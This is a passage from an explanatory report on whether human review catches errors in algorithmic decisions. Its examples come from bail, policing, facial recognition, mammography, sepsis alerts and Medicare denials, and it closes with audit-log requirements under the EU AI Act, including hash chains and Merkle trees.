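Other evidence is much less favourable to discretion. Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that leaving bail decisions to a predictive algorithm could cut jail populations by 42% with no rise in crime. The estimate depends on an assumption about what people detained by judges would have done if released, which nobody could observe.

In one American bail system, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges appeared to use more of the relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events. As an example of such a reaction, Albright mentions evidence that judges become harsher after the police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

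In a presentation of the Kentucky study, Albright reported that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same scores. Some of those judges may have known relevant facts that the checklist left out.

A general call for judges to override more often would probably add errors, as it would at the benefits office. A court would do better to record the reason for each override and compare later outcomes by judge and by group. This comparison would still miss wrongful detentions, because they leave no later outcome to compare. The court would also learn little from a reason as short as "flight risk".

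### Durham and Spain

Police officers have less time than judges to consider a score, and often no lawyer is present to dispute it. In 2017 Durham Constabulary in England began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which sorted arrested people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers used the score to help decide whether to charge a suspect or offer them a place on Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme. Officers still made the decision, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the score. The EDPS treats this as automation bias but does not report how often officers overrode the score. Durham stopped using HART in 2020.

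Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A police force could therefore be tempted to present an officer's signature as such an assessment.

In Spain, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire and the VioGén software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the police must give her. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. The 95% agreement rate mentioned earlier comes from an outside audit that the Eticas Foundation published in 2022. The auditors had no access to the system's data and relied on public information and interviews, including with women who had gone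 through the process. They concluded that the system was meant to support officers but was largely automatic in practice, and they called for independent scrutiny.

The rule that officers may only raise the risk level reflects a judgment that wrongly lowering it, which could leave a woman without protection, is worse than raising it unnecessarily, which uses up police time. The rule helps only if officers notice cases that the software has rated too low. The New York Times reported in 2024 that of 98 women killed after the police had scored their cases, 55 had a negligible or low rating.

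Many deaths will follow low ratings even if the software ranks women's risk correctly. Suppose 100,000 women have low ratings and a 1 in 10,000 risk of being killed, and 5,000 have high ratings and ten times that risk. Ten women would die in the first group and five in the second. The number of deaths after low ratings therefore does not by itself show that the scores were poor, but an officer who reviews only high scores would miss those cases. In 2025 the interior ministry introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, which abolished the lowest level.

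### From a face on video to an arrest

A facial recognition match, unlike a risk score, concerns a past event, so the police can check it. In a typical search, the software converts a face from a security camera picture into a set of numbers, compares it with stored photographs and returns the most similar ones. These may look convincing even when the offender's photograph is not in the database. An analyst compares the candidates by eye and picks one as a lead. A detective may then put that person's photograph in a line-up, and if a witness chooses it, the identification looks like a second piece of evidence.

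A witness's agreement with a face recognition match adds less than it seems to, because the software has already searched for someone who resembles the offender. If one adult in 100,000 looks enough like the blurred figure in an image to convince a witness, a database of five million people will contain about 50 of them. Two analysts and a witness could all honestly agree on the wrong one. Useful corroboration comes from evidence unrelated to the person's appearance. Suppose telephone records place the suspect near the scene at the time of the crime, and only one innocent person in 1,000 would have been there. The expected number of innocent people who fit both facts falls from 50 to 0.05.

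Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a still from the shop's video to an old driving-licence photograph of him. The person who then picked him out of a photo line-up had watched the same video but had not witnessed the theft. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a facial recognition search and a line-up, though she was eight months pregnant and nobody had described a pregnant offender.

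Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before they show a witness a photograph of someone identified by facial recognition, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The police also agreed to train officers and to review cases since 2017 in which they used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

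Other forces have kept making the same mistake. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 American police departments had arrested people after a facial recognition match without any independent evidence. In April 2025, after a search and a photo line-up, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. His phone's location data put him miles away. An officer could have compared his height with the description before the arrest.

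Maryland law has required independent evidence since October 2024. The AI Act will forbid police from making a decision that legally harms someone based solely on a later search of recorded images, but this ban is one of the high-risk duties that now begin in December 2027. The Act's two-person rule, described earlier, would not have helped much in Detroit if both people had only looked at the two photographs.

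South Wales Police used cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and an officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held this use unlawful. The rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras, and the force's data-protection assessment was inadequate. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. It relied partly on the officer's check, but the court considered that insufficient because people also make mistakes, particularly when they identify faces.

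The court in *Bridges* did not say what evidence police need for an arrest. Its point about testing became more pressing in December 2025, when the Home Office published tests of software that police used to search custody photographs. At one setting, when the person was not in the database, the software returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. An officer who checks one match at a time cannot notice such a difference.

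## Health care decisions

Doctors who use AI often have the evidence itself and long training in judging it, which many of the caseworkers and police officers described so far lacked. A radiologist sees the whole mammogram as well as the software's suggestion, so human review ought to work better here than in a benefits office. Health care also includes decisions by insurers and health services about whether to provide or pay for treatment. In these decisions, the reviewer works from a file and may never meet the patient.

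### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists notice bad advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images, and gave them suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the study's publisher. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly.

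| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who accepted all 40 suggestions without looking at the images would have been right 70% of the time. If the rates in the table held across those 40 images, only the very experienced group, the five most senior readers, matched that, at about 71%. The inexperienced group was right about 62% of the time and the moderately experienced group about 64%.

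The system was simulated, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy software that was wrong in 30% of cases. But radiologists might be less vigilant with a more accurate product and catch an even smaller share of its mistakes, so the result isn't necessarily too pessimistic.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer pilot study of a commercial product by Yan Chen and colleagues, which appeared in July 2026. Ten readers judged 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with the AI. In the 14 cases where the software failed to mark the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intensively.

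False alarms did not have the same effect. In the 14 cases where the AI marked something harmless, readers were more often right with its help than without it (39% against 21%). They could inspect a mark and dismiss it, but had nothing in particular to examine when an image was unmarked. This pattern resembles the omission errors described earlier and suggests that a hospital testing its reviewers should include cases where the software fails to mark a problem. The study was small, though, and the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers, so the test set was unusually hard.

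Trials in real screening have had much better results. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks. Results from 2025 showed that the AI group had 29% more cancers detected, with 44% fewer readings. In January 2026 the team reported that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. This met the trial's criterion for showing that screening with AI was no worse than standard screening.

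These findings are compatible because the experiments measured what happens when the AI is wrong, while the trial measured the effect on everyone. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer and the software fails to mark 100 of them. If readers would have found 71 of those 100 cancers without the AI but find only 39 with it, they miss 32 more. If the software's marks help them find 45 more of the other 900, screening finds 13 more cancers overall, but some women are worse off than they would have been without the software.

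A hospital can reduce that loss by having radiologists judge the image first, one of the remedies for over-reliance described earlier. In PRAIM, a large German screening study from 2025, the software prompted radiologists when they had judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after such prompts.

Regular use of AI may also weaken doctors' skills, as it may weaken caseworkers'. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI. Afterwards, the same doctors found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The drop is consistent with a loss of skill, though other things may have changed over the same months.

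### Sepsis alerts

A radiologist examines every mammogram whatever the software does, whereas an alert system is meant to identify which patients need attention. Such systems suit sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early treatment saves lives and the signs are easy to miss. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

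*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients (US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute). Only 12% of the alerts were correct (Patient Safety Solutions), so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model added little to what clinicians already knew. Of the patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

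Missed cases and false alerts both weaken human review. If the model misses a case, staff have no recommendation to review and may take the lack of an alert as reassurance. If it raises too many false alerts, they start to dismiss alerts without looking, which is known as alert fatigue. Lowering the alert threshold would reduce missed cases but worsen alert fatigue.

Epic disputed the result, partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he considered a definition based on billing codes too imprecise to be useful to patients. This matters to any hospital that buys such a model, because a vendor can report an honest accuracy figure for an outcome that the hospital's doctors do not care about.

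Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't (0.5 is chance). The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

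False alerts remained common. When the team set each site's threshold so that the model detected 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In Michigan this would have meant about 44 patients flagged wrongly every day and seven flagged correctly. The model also recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. If every high score triggered an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

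The threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a Michigan hospital that copied Emory's threshold would have missed far more patients. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the model is unreliable that early if a blood count is not available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so the detection rate across all cases there was about 42%.

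Even these figures may overstate the model's performance. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, which leaves out people whose sepsis nobody recognised. Alerts may also have prompted some of those orders and so helped produce the outcome they predicted. The researchers found no jump in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect like this less likely. They did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

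### Can the clinician check the basis?

American law makes a clinician's ability to check a recommendation part of the boundary of medical-device regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it before sale. The software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests or monitors;
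- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports or makes recommendations to a health professional;
- the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, and is not meant to rely primarily on them.

Mammography software fails the first condition, however well its output is explained. A program that matches a patient's record to a published treatment guideline, and shows both, can meet all four conditions. Meeting them is much harder for a sepsis score from a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, because a nurse can see the patient's temperature and blood results but cannot work out how the model turned them into a score of 37. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that raises sepsis alerts among its examples of devices. It also recommended that exempt software include a plain-language description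 of its logic, data and validation, and flag missing or unusual patient information.

The FDA replaced that guidance in January 2026. It had previously treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That is sensible where a guideline allows only one treatment, but a single recommendation gives the clinician less to compare. The FDA could not remove the condition on independent review because it is in the statute.

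The mammography experiments show how limited this condition is as a safeguard, because radiologists followed wrong suggestions even with the full image in front of them. The legal test is what the software is designed to let a professional do, but a patient's safety depends on whether the professional has the time and inclination to do it.

Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required suppliers of certified health-record software to give users access to 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, training data, validation and known limitations. In December 2025 the health department proposed abolishing this duty, often called the model-card requirement, as part of a wider reduction of certification rules. It is unclear whether the department has finalized the change. A hospital could use the information to reject an unsuitable model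 before buying it, but would still need its own tests, because Michigan could not have learned from a national document that its threshold should be 14.

England's National Health Service (NHS) requires more of the organisation that uses the software. It has two mandatory clinical safety standards for health IT, which apply whether or not a product counts as a medical device. DCB0129 covers manufacturers and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy their products, a division similar to the AI Act's providers and deployers. Manufacturers and deploying organisations must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. They must also keep a log of hazards, rate the severity and likelihood of each, and explain in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable.

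For a sepsis model, the manufacturer's log might include a missing blood count. The hospital's log should include a nurse who dismisses a correct alert because the previous seven were false. That hazard depends on staffing and can't be found in the code. The NHS approach therefore covers the clinician's working conditions better than the American exemption. But the standards prescribe a process for managing risk and don't set a minimum rate for catching errors. A hospital could write "clinician reviews the output" as its control for every hazard without ever testing whether clinicians notice errors.

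### The nH Predict lawsuit

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people. About half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they pay for it. They can also end payment for a stay in a nursing facility while the patient is still there.

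In 2020 UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth, whose nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient with a database of six million others. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* describes a class action that patients' families filed in Minnesota in November 2023. The families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict's estimates in place of doctors' judgment and disciplined employees who deviated from them. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying while he still had severe muscle weakness, and he spent about $150,000 on care before he died.

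InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the news outlet STAT that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the software projected. For a single stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Managers may have measured an average over many patients, but even then a coordinator who kept one patient longer would have had to shorten other patients' stays. If the report is right, staff had a strong reason to follow the estimate even though they formally had the power to depart from it.

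Few of these facts are settled. naviHealth said in 2023 that it did not use the model to make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, admits that Lokken had fractures and received physical therapy, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that the insurer did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies the central allegations.

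In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let two based on the insurance contract continue, according to *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* (Becker's). UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves the question of whether nH Predict made them for later in the case. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the families' account, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as software, so the increase doesn't show what the model contributed.

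The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and its purpose, the savings the company expected, its internal AI review board, and how it evaluated the employees who recommended care. The company did not have to disclose the source code or data. That may matter little in this dispute, because the contract concerns who made the decisions, and targets and disciplinary records are better evidence of that than code. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

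### Appeals and reversals

The complaint says that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, so their reversal rate is weak evidence of how many other denials were wrong.

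Government figures cover far more decisions. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) gives the results for 19 companies in June 2024, and EIN Presswire's *HHS OIG reports highlight MA insurer denials for long-term care, rehab services* gives those for naviHealth. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) describes a companion report on rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals.

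| Decisions | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorisations, 2023 (HEALTH CARE un-covered) | 3.2 million of nearly 50 million | about 12% | more than 80% |
| Nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 (PALTmed) | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| The same, handled by naviHealth (EIN Presswire) | 14% | not given | 97% |
| Rehabilitation facilities, June 2024 (HealthDay) | 54% | not given | 43% |
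| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 (HealthDay) | 65% | not given | 36% |

For every 1,000 denied nursing-facility admissions, patients or their doctors appealed 180, and the insurers reversed 171. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of the denials were wrong. The share could be as high as 99%, because nobody reconsidered the other 820. Some reversals may have relied on medical records that the first reviewer had not seen. The inspector general still concluded that insurers had initially denied necessary care to some people, and the 95% reversal rate supports that conclusion.

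These admission figures do not measure the effect of nH Predict, which forecasts the length of a stay. UnitedHealth denied 66% of requests for rehabilitation facilities and 71% for long-term care hospitals, and these denials are even harder to attribute to the algorithm. The company said in a declaration, which the families did not rebut, that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either type of facility, so an insurer can evidently deny most requests without it. For-profit plans denied more requests than non-profit ones, which the investigators said might reflect financial incentives.

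A successful appeal does not undo all the harm of a denial. HealthDay reports that patients usually wait in hospital for the result, often for five or six days, and remain at risk of infections and falls. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* says the inspector general plans to examine individual case files. That should give a better estimate of the error rate than appeals can, because a sample of files can include patients who never appealed.

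### Who must decide

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history and the doctor's recommendations. A physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review any decision to refuse care as unnecessary before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained that an insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay but must reassess the patient before stopping payment, and may not rely on the prediction alone. Lokken was denied care in 2022, before these rules took effect.

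The rules specify whose judgment counts but set no minimum time for a review. A separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that its PxDx system let doctors sign denials in batches, at about one claim a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. A California law in force since 2025 goes further for many of the insurers the state regulates, allowing only a licensed clinician to deny care on grounds of medical necessity. It does little for Medicare Advantage members, because federal law overrides most state rules on their plans.

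Traditional Medicare, which pays doctors and hospitals directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began testing it with AI in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a programme called WISeR, due to run until the end of 2031. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* notes that the programme covers a limited set of services. They include skin substitutes and some knee operations, which CMS considers prone to waste or fraud. A provider can choose not to request approval beforehand, but then faces a review before Medicare pays.

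The technology companies that run WISeR may use AI to assess requests, but only a qualified clinician may decide to refuse payment. CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality and speed. The reviewing clinician therefore works for a company that earns more when she agrees with the software's recommendation to refuse.

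## What an audit trail must record

The families suing over nH Predict have to establish, years later, whether a physician or a software estimate ended a patient's care. Records made at the time are the best evidence of this. The benefits office would need the same kind of record if the claimant with the late wages appealed, because the caseworker is unlikely to remember one file among thousands.

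### One claim, field by field

Suppose the model flags her April claim in the early hours of 12 May, and a caseworker confirms the suspension that morning. Her employer had paid €330 of her March wages on 3 April. In this example, the law counts wages in the month she earned them, so the office should have kept paying her. The table shows a complete entry for the claim and, for each field, the question that nobody could reliably answer later if that field were missing.

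| Field | Entry for this claim | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and source | April income: €1,150 declared, €1,480 in the tax authority's record, fetched 12 May, 02:14 | Did the office have wrong figures, or misread correct ones? |
| Model and rule version | Model 3.2; income rule in force since 1 January | Was this the model the office had tested, and which rule applied? |
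| Score | 63 | How far above the cut-off was the claim? |
| Threshold | 50 | Would the same score have led to a suspension a month earlier? |
| Explanation shown | "Declared income is €330 below tax record" | Did the screen point the caseworker towards the late wages? |
| Reviewer's role | Caseworker; may override without approval | Did he have the authority to disagree? |
| Time open | 10:31:20 to 10:32:00 | Did he have time to read anything? |
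| Evidence consulted | Income comparison; payslips on file but not opened | Did he overlook the payslips, or did the office not have them? |
| Decision | Suspension confirmed, 10:32:00 | Did a person decide before the payment stopped? |
| Reason | "Undeclared income" | Which fact and which legal condition did he rely on? |
| Later correction | 30 June: second caseworker restores the payment; wages belonged to March | Did the office ever learn that the recommendation was wrong? |

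The entry must contain the figures themselves. If it only linked to the tax record and the tax authority later moved the €330 to March, anyone who followed the link in August would find €1,150 in both places and no reason for the suspension. The office should also store the explanation exactly as the caseworker saw it, because regenerating it might change the wording. It should record the correction in a new entry linked to the first. If the second caseworker changed "confirmed" to "overridden" in the original entry, the file would show a careful review that never took place.

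Claims that score below 50 need a shorter entry with the inputs, versions, score and threshold. Without it, an auditor could not look for claims the model should have flagged.

### Events and reasons

Software can fill in most of these fields without the caseworker's help. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging (ISO/IEC 24970), lists what an entry can contain: a timestamp, the source of the entry, an event type code, the data itself and a severity level. Its examples of events include an error, a model output and a user's override.

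Such a technical event log depends on accurate clocks. If the office keeps payslips in a separate system whose clock runs a minute fast, a payslip opened at 10:31:30 will be logged at 10:32:30. A caseworker who then confirmed the suspension at 10:32:00 would appear to have looked at the evidence only after deciding. The draft standard therefore requires the provider to justify the precision of its timestamps, and recommends that entries follow the order of events where technically feasible.

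An audit trail may also need to record omissions. A second draft standard, prEN 18229-1, from the same European series as the DIN human-oversight draft described earlier, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur. Under this definition, the office could log that a caseworker confirmed a suspension without opening the payslips, provided that someone had decided beforehand that he should open them.

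But even a perfect event log can show only that the caseworker opened a payslip, not whether he noticed the payment date or how he interpreted it. The office also needs him to write down his reasoning. The event log alone would only partly meet the ICO's request for a record of how the person was involved. Similarly, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejects an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It wants a named reviewer with defined authority, the trigger for intervening, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

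A written reason is only the caseworker's own account, and he may have come up with it after making his decision. Its value depends on whether someone else can check it. The reason "undeclared income" just repeats the recommendation. If he had written "payslip of 3 April covers work done in April", a colleague could have opened the payslip and found that he was wrong.

### What the AI Act requires

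Article 12 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor its product after sale, and help the deployer monitor the system in use.

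All three purposes concern the system. Article 12 has no general list of fields, so it does not expressly require the benefits office's model to record a threshold, the caseworker's role or his reason. The DIN series draft of prEN 18229-1 similarly defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct from the automatic logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The office's model could pass that test for the morning of 12 May even though its recommendation was wrong, because it worked as designed.

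The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification. Those systems must at least be able to record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 requires the log to identify a reviewer only for these systems. That record would help a court find out who checked a face match, but not how carefully they checked it.

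Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

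The words "under its control" could leave the audit trail divided between two organisations. If the software company runs the model on its own servers, it may hold the inputs and scores, while the office holds the record of what the caseworker opened and clicked. Each could keep everything the Act requires and still be unable to reconstruct the decision alone. The contract should therefore give the office a copy of the company's entries and require both to use the same claim number. The office should also practise retrieving the records. The IAPP observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The office can test this by asking someone outside the team to reconstruct a randomly chosen decision from last year.

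### Six months and the length of a dispute

Six months is short even for an ordinary appeal. Suppose the claimant has six weeks to object, the office has twelve weeks to reply, and she then has another six weeks to go to court. If both sides use all their time, the case reaches the court after 24 weeks, about two weeks before the minimum period ends, so the logs could be deleted before the first hearing.

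Investigators and courts may need logs years after a decision. The Robodebt inquiry started about seven years after the scheme did, Michigan's Supreme Court was still ruling on MiDAS about nine years after the agency started using it, and the nH Predict case should be ready for trial at least five years after the insurer stopped paying for Gene Lokken's care. An office that deleted its logs after six months could have destroyed important evidence in these disputes before anyone knew it would be needed.

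The AI Act's enforcement period is also longer than its minimum retention period for logs. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 gives the Commission's AI Office five years from an infringement to fine the companies it supervises directly. The AI Office can order those companies to retain data, but this does not recover logs they have already deleted.

An office that wants to keep its logs for longer than the six-month minimum can rely on the word "appropriate". For a system that stops people's income, an appropriate period should at least cover the time in which they can appeal and the appeal itself. The DIN draft prEN 18229-1 supports this reading. If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, it requires the provider to arrange for the logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even if the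 person is unaware of it, which matters for a claimant who doesn't know that a model scored her. It is debatable whether a suspension counts as irreversible, since the office can repay the money but can't give a family back the home it lost in the meantime.

However, data-protection law forbids an office to keep personal data longer than it needs them. The office can meet both duties by keeping some records longer than others. It could delete readings of processor load or network traffic after six months, but keep the eleven fields in the table until the deadline for the last possible appeal has passed, and longer if someone has already started a case. The amending regulation extends the Commission's duty to issue guidelines on high-risk systems to cover Article 26, so more precise advice on retention may follow.

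### Two standards

The Act leaves much of the detail to the two draft standards. ISO/IEC 24970 contains the technical specification, and prEN 18229-1 refers to it and fits it to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that this division follows the Vienna Agreement, under which the international and European standards bodies have avoided duplicating each other's work since 1991. The annex to prEN 18229-1 maps that standard's clauses to the Act's requirements, and this mapping can eventually give a provider the presumption of conformity.

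The software company would therefore use the European standard, prEN 18229-1, to work out which events it must log and why, and the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, to design the log. The European standard starts from hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and the deployer's needs. The international standard sets out the situations that should trigger an entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests, signs of bias or declining accuracy, and human intervention.

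VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association, suggests that the international draft on logging is most useful to engineers looking for faults. The summary says logs must capture, among other things, error codes, failed operations, retries, recovery steps, timestamps and, where privacy permits, user identities. But a caseworker who confirms a wrong suspension in forty seconds produces no error code, so the office would have to specify its own fields for evidence and reasons. The draft allows this because it does not prescribe a fixed structure and ISO/IEC names user redress among the possible objectives of logging.

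Neither standard was final in June 2026. Smith reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft, the last stage before publication, and that prEN 18229-1 had reached public enquiry, when national standards bodies collect comments and vote. DIN's project listing, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), already uses the designation ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still labels the European version a final draft. The planned publication date for prEN 18229-1 in the standards catalogue is 30 May 2027, about six months before the high-risk duties begin for systems such as the benefits office's model. A company that waits for the final text could have very little time to redesign its logs, especially if publication is delayed.

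### Detecting changes to the log

A log is weak evidence if the office can quietly rewrite it before an appeal. ISO/IEC's draft describes integrity checking as a way to ensure log data are accurate, complete and free from tampering. Cryptography can help a great deal against tampering, but much less with accuracy and completeness.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same code. To make a hash chain, the software includes the previous hash in each new calculation:

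- hash 1 = H(entry 1)
- hash 2 = H(entry 2 + hash 1)
- hash 3 = H(entry 3 + hash 2), and so on.

Suppose someone at the office later changes "payslips not opened" to "payslips opened" in entry 500. Hash 500 no longer matches the entry. If he replaces hash 500 as well, hash 501 no longer matches, because the software calculated it from the old hash 500. Each replacement causes a mismatch at the next hash, through to the end of the log.

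He could get round this by recalculating every hash from entry 500 onwards, which takes a computer a moment. A chain kept entirely inside the office therefore proves little, so the office has to send the latest hash regularly to someone it does not control, such as an ombudsman. If it does so at six every evening, anyone can recalculate the hash for 12 May from the log and compare it with the ombudsman's copy. The caseworker's entry from 10:32 can then be changed undetected only until six, about seven and a half hours later.

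To check a single entry in a chain, the claimant's lawyer would need data from every later entry up to the next hash that the ombudsman holds. A Merkle tree makes this check shorter. The software hashes each entry separately, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, the root, remains, which the ombudsman holds.

With eight entries, this takes three rounds. With a million it takes 20, because 20 doublings of one give 1,048,576. To prove that the claimant's entry is among a million, the office gives her lawyer the entry and 20 hashes, one from each level of the tree. The lawyer hashes the entry, combines the result with the first of the 20, hashes the pair, and repeats this with the other 19. If the final result equals the ombudsman's root, the entry was in the log, in exactly this wording, when the office sent the root. The 20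 hashes take up 640 bytes. They don't reveal anyone else's entry, as long as the software adds a random number to each entry before hashing it. Without that number, someone could guess a short entry and test the guess by hashing it.

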